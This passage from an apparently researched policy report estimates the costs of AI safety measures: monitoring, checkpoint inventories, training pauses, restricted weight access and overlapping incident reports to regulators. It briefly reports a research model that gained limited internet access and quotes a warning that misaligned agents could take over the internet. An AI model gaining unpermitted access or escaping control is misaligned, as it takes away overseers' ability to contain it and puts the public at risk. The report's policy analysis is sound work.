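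OpenAI did not say how much inference it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the yearly total, which could be large. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing power under its agreements with SpaceXAI alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If half of that went on inference that needed monitoring, the monitoring would cost $310 million a month at OpenAI's rate.

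An inventory needs far less computing power. Hashing the 1.4 petabytes of checkpoints in the earlier example would take about 390 machine-hours, or less than $1,200 at the same price. Most of the cost would be salaries for the people who build the system and explain the files it finds. No developer appears to have published a figure for these salaries.

### Lost time

Four delays in 2026 give some idea of what safety work costs in time. OpenAI disclosed the September pause in November.

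| What the company delayed | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer | Securing research systems and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Checking safeguards and gathering evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
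| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Improving weight security and alignment |

Neither company blamed record-keeping or incident reporting for any of these delays. Anthropic's work on weight security may include better records, but the company has given no breakdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates either. Anthropic had already attributed a delay of "more than a month" to protecting the weights from theft in the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public.

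OpenAI's review of its research workloads after the Hugging Face break-in would have gone faster if each job had already had a record of its owner, tools and network access, and that might have shortened the company's first delay.

A pause that left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would waste about $100 million at the assumed price, but a developer can put many of the chips to other uses. OpenAI, for instance, moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first.

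A pause may set back progress by much less than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that their model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Anthropic loses less progress because its other research continues during the delay. The small effect also means that the delay gains little time for anyone who hoped to postpone those capabilities.

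Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more, because it would push back full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it continued throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. Anthropic can follow the rule only if it knows which model each research job is using, so this delay does depend on good records.

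Companies also worry about losing their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers so closely. A six-week delay equals a bit under a quarter of the current lead. But holding back finished models may shrink the lead only slightly, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

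### Researchers' working hours

Limits on access to the weights and on outgoing data take up staff time, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether companies could operate under them. Of the 32 experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, so they knew the work well but would also have to follow the restrictions themselves.

The dispute is partly about how much working time staff lose to access restrictions, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose a developer cuts access from 1,000 people to 30, and the other 970 have to work through restricted interfaces. If each loses one hour a week, at $500 an hour for 48 weeks a year, the cost is about $23 million a year. If each loses a full day a week, it is about $186 million. A company of Anthropic's size might accept even the larger cost, but the lost research could matter more to it than the salaries.

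A developer could measure the delays caused by restricted interfaces by moving one team to them for a month. It could also set a limit on outgoing data that at first only triggers warnings, then count how many legitimate transfers the limit would have blocked.

Inviting outsiders in takes up time too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because protecting trade secrets makes it expensive and annoying. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

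### What the government expects reporting to cost

The closest official cost estimate is for incident reporting in cyber security. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and information technology, to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The US cyber security agency estimated that its proposed rule to implement the act would cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033 (CISA, 2024).

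| | Total | Average per report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to industry | $1.4 billion | $6,650 |
| Cost to government | $1.2 billion | $5,700 |
| Reports | 210,525 | |
| Companies and other bodies covered | 316,244 | |

Industry's share is about $4,400 per organisation over the whole period, or $400 a year. The largest part is for learning what the rule requires, followed by preserving records and then the reports themselves.

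The rule is not yet in force. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The final cost estimate may differ because companies objected to the draft. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists complaints that the draft covered too many firms, would overwhelm the agency with minor reports and did little to align with existing rules.

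About 98% of the organisations in this estimate are small, so a frontier developer would spend more than the average. Even at a thousand times the average, it would spend about $400,000 a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. The estimate excludes the cost of monitoring models and securing weights, so it supports only the conclusion that filing reports and keeping the related records is cheap for a company of this size.

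The government's costs would not shrink in proportion to the number of companies, because an office that receives ten AI reports a year still needs people who can understand them at short notice. Twenty specialists at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or $600,000 per report. That is expensive for one report, but far less than the cost of one month of monitoring in the example above.

### Five reports about one theft

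Suppose someone steals model weights from a publicly traded US developer with defence contracts, and nobody has been hurt. The three state laws would not apply yet for that reason, but the developer could still have to file up to five reports.

| Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US defence department | 72 hours | In force for cleared contractors |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator | 4 days after the company decides the theft is important to investors | In force |
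| European Commission's AI Office | 5 days | Applies to companies that follow the EU code |
| CISA | 72 hours | Rule under review |
| US Commerce Department | 72 hours | FRONTIER Act pending |

Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that the first two duties will continue after the CIRCIA rule takes effect. Anthropic has had to consider the second since its shares began trading on 19 November.

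Five reports would cost the developer about $33,000 at CISA's estimated average. The staff time matters more, because the few engineers who understand the theft would have to answer five sets of questions while trying to contain it. If different people write the reports on different days, the accounts may also contradict each other, and a lawyer could later present an honest mistake as a lie.

A single form would avoid much of this duplication. The developer would enter the common facts once, and each authority would add only the questions it needs. CIRCIA already allows a limited version of this. A company doesn't have to report to CISA if it gives another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. Since the CIRCIA rule and the FRONTIER Act both set a 72-hour deadline, an agreement between CISA and the Commerce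 Department could let developers file one report instead of two.

CISA's new voluntary form, released on 9 November, also uses standard terms for attack methods so that analysts can spot links between reports. For AI incidents, it would need extra fields for the model version, the hash of any stolen file and the agent's assigned task. The notice to investors would have to stay separate because it is public. A shared database of AI incidents would attract more attackers than five partial ones, so some of the savings would have to be spent on protecting it.

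### Who pays

Small organisations bear much of the burden under CIRCIA. CRN's *CISA* gives their number as 310,855. By contrast, the AI laws' computing thresholds exclude most developers.

A smaller company that does cross the threshold would spend a larger share of its revenue on the fixed costs. If a basic inventory and reporting team cost $5 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a developer earning $50 million, but about 0.015% for one with Anthropic's annualized revenue. Shared open-source software for registering checkpoints would help the smaller company most.

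Cloud providers would have to supply logs and search their storage for forgotten copies, and they would presumably charge for it. SpaceXAI rents computing power to Anthropic but also competes with it, so the more detail Anthropic gives SpaceXAI about which machines hold its weights, the more SpaceXAI could learn about Anthropic's plans.

Some supporters of open-weight models fear that a regulator could lower the FRONTIER Act's thresholds and use it to stop open releases. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks critics would call any law that deals with catastrophic risk an attack on open models, even one that restricted only closed developers. A publisher of open weights usually can't see what people do with its model, so it couldn't comply with a duty to report every harm. Requiring it to report only the harms it learns about would add little work.

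### Fear of antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, so company lawyers worry when rivals share information. In his September essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei called common standards and limits on the pace of progress "legally challenging" and asked for a US government exemption, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

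Sharing incident information carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. A warning that a particular storage setting exposes files fits that description well. Telling competitors that a developer has stopped its largest training run until March is riskier because they learn when to expect its next model.

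Mandatory reporting to a government avoids most of the problem, because each company is obeying a law rather than making an agreement with its rivals. The authority can then pass on the technical warning without the business plans. For voluntary sharing, official guidance with examples of what companies may say would probably be cheaper and quicker than a new exemption.

### The cost of doing without

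There seems to be no published estimate of what the theft of a frontier model would cost. The price of training the model is a poor substitute, because the owner still has the model after the theft. The owner loses part of its lead over competitors, and what the thief does with the copy may harm other people.

The largest figure comes from Amodei, who worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet, "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the warning but doubts that Amodei's proposals would address the risk. Amodei's figure refers to a future accident he worries about and does not estimate the damage from a theft or an unreported incident.

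The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* compares the rule's cost of $2.6 billion over 11 years with an estimated $450 billion in US losses from ordinary cybercrime in 2024. The rule would pay for itself if it reduced annual losses on that scale by about 0.05%. Nobody has shown that it would, and CISA's summary describes the benefits without quantifying them.

A similar calculation for AI depends heavily on the size of the harm. Suppose records, reporting and tighter access cost a developer $100 million a year.

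| Harm from one incident | Incidents the measures must prevent to break even |
|---|---|
| $200 million | One every 2 years |
| $10 billion | One every 100 years |
| $200 billion | One every 2,000 years |

Bad records can also be expensive without any theft, as the Los Alamos shutdown over two disks that never existed demonstrated.

A developer deciding how much to spend on these measures will mainly consider its own losses, but if it saves money by keeping poor records, its rivals and the public bear part of the risk. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned it might not get adequate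 insurance.

Rules that apply to every developer would reduce that temptation. Some measures may still cost more than a company can recover from its customers, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in those. Among all the security work its experts considered, they ranked sharing threat and incident information second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, and incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness.
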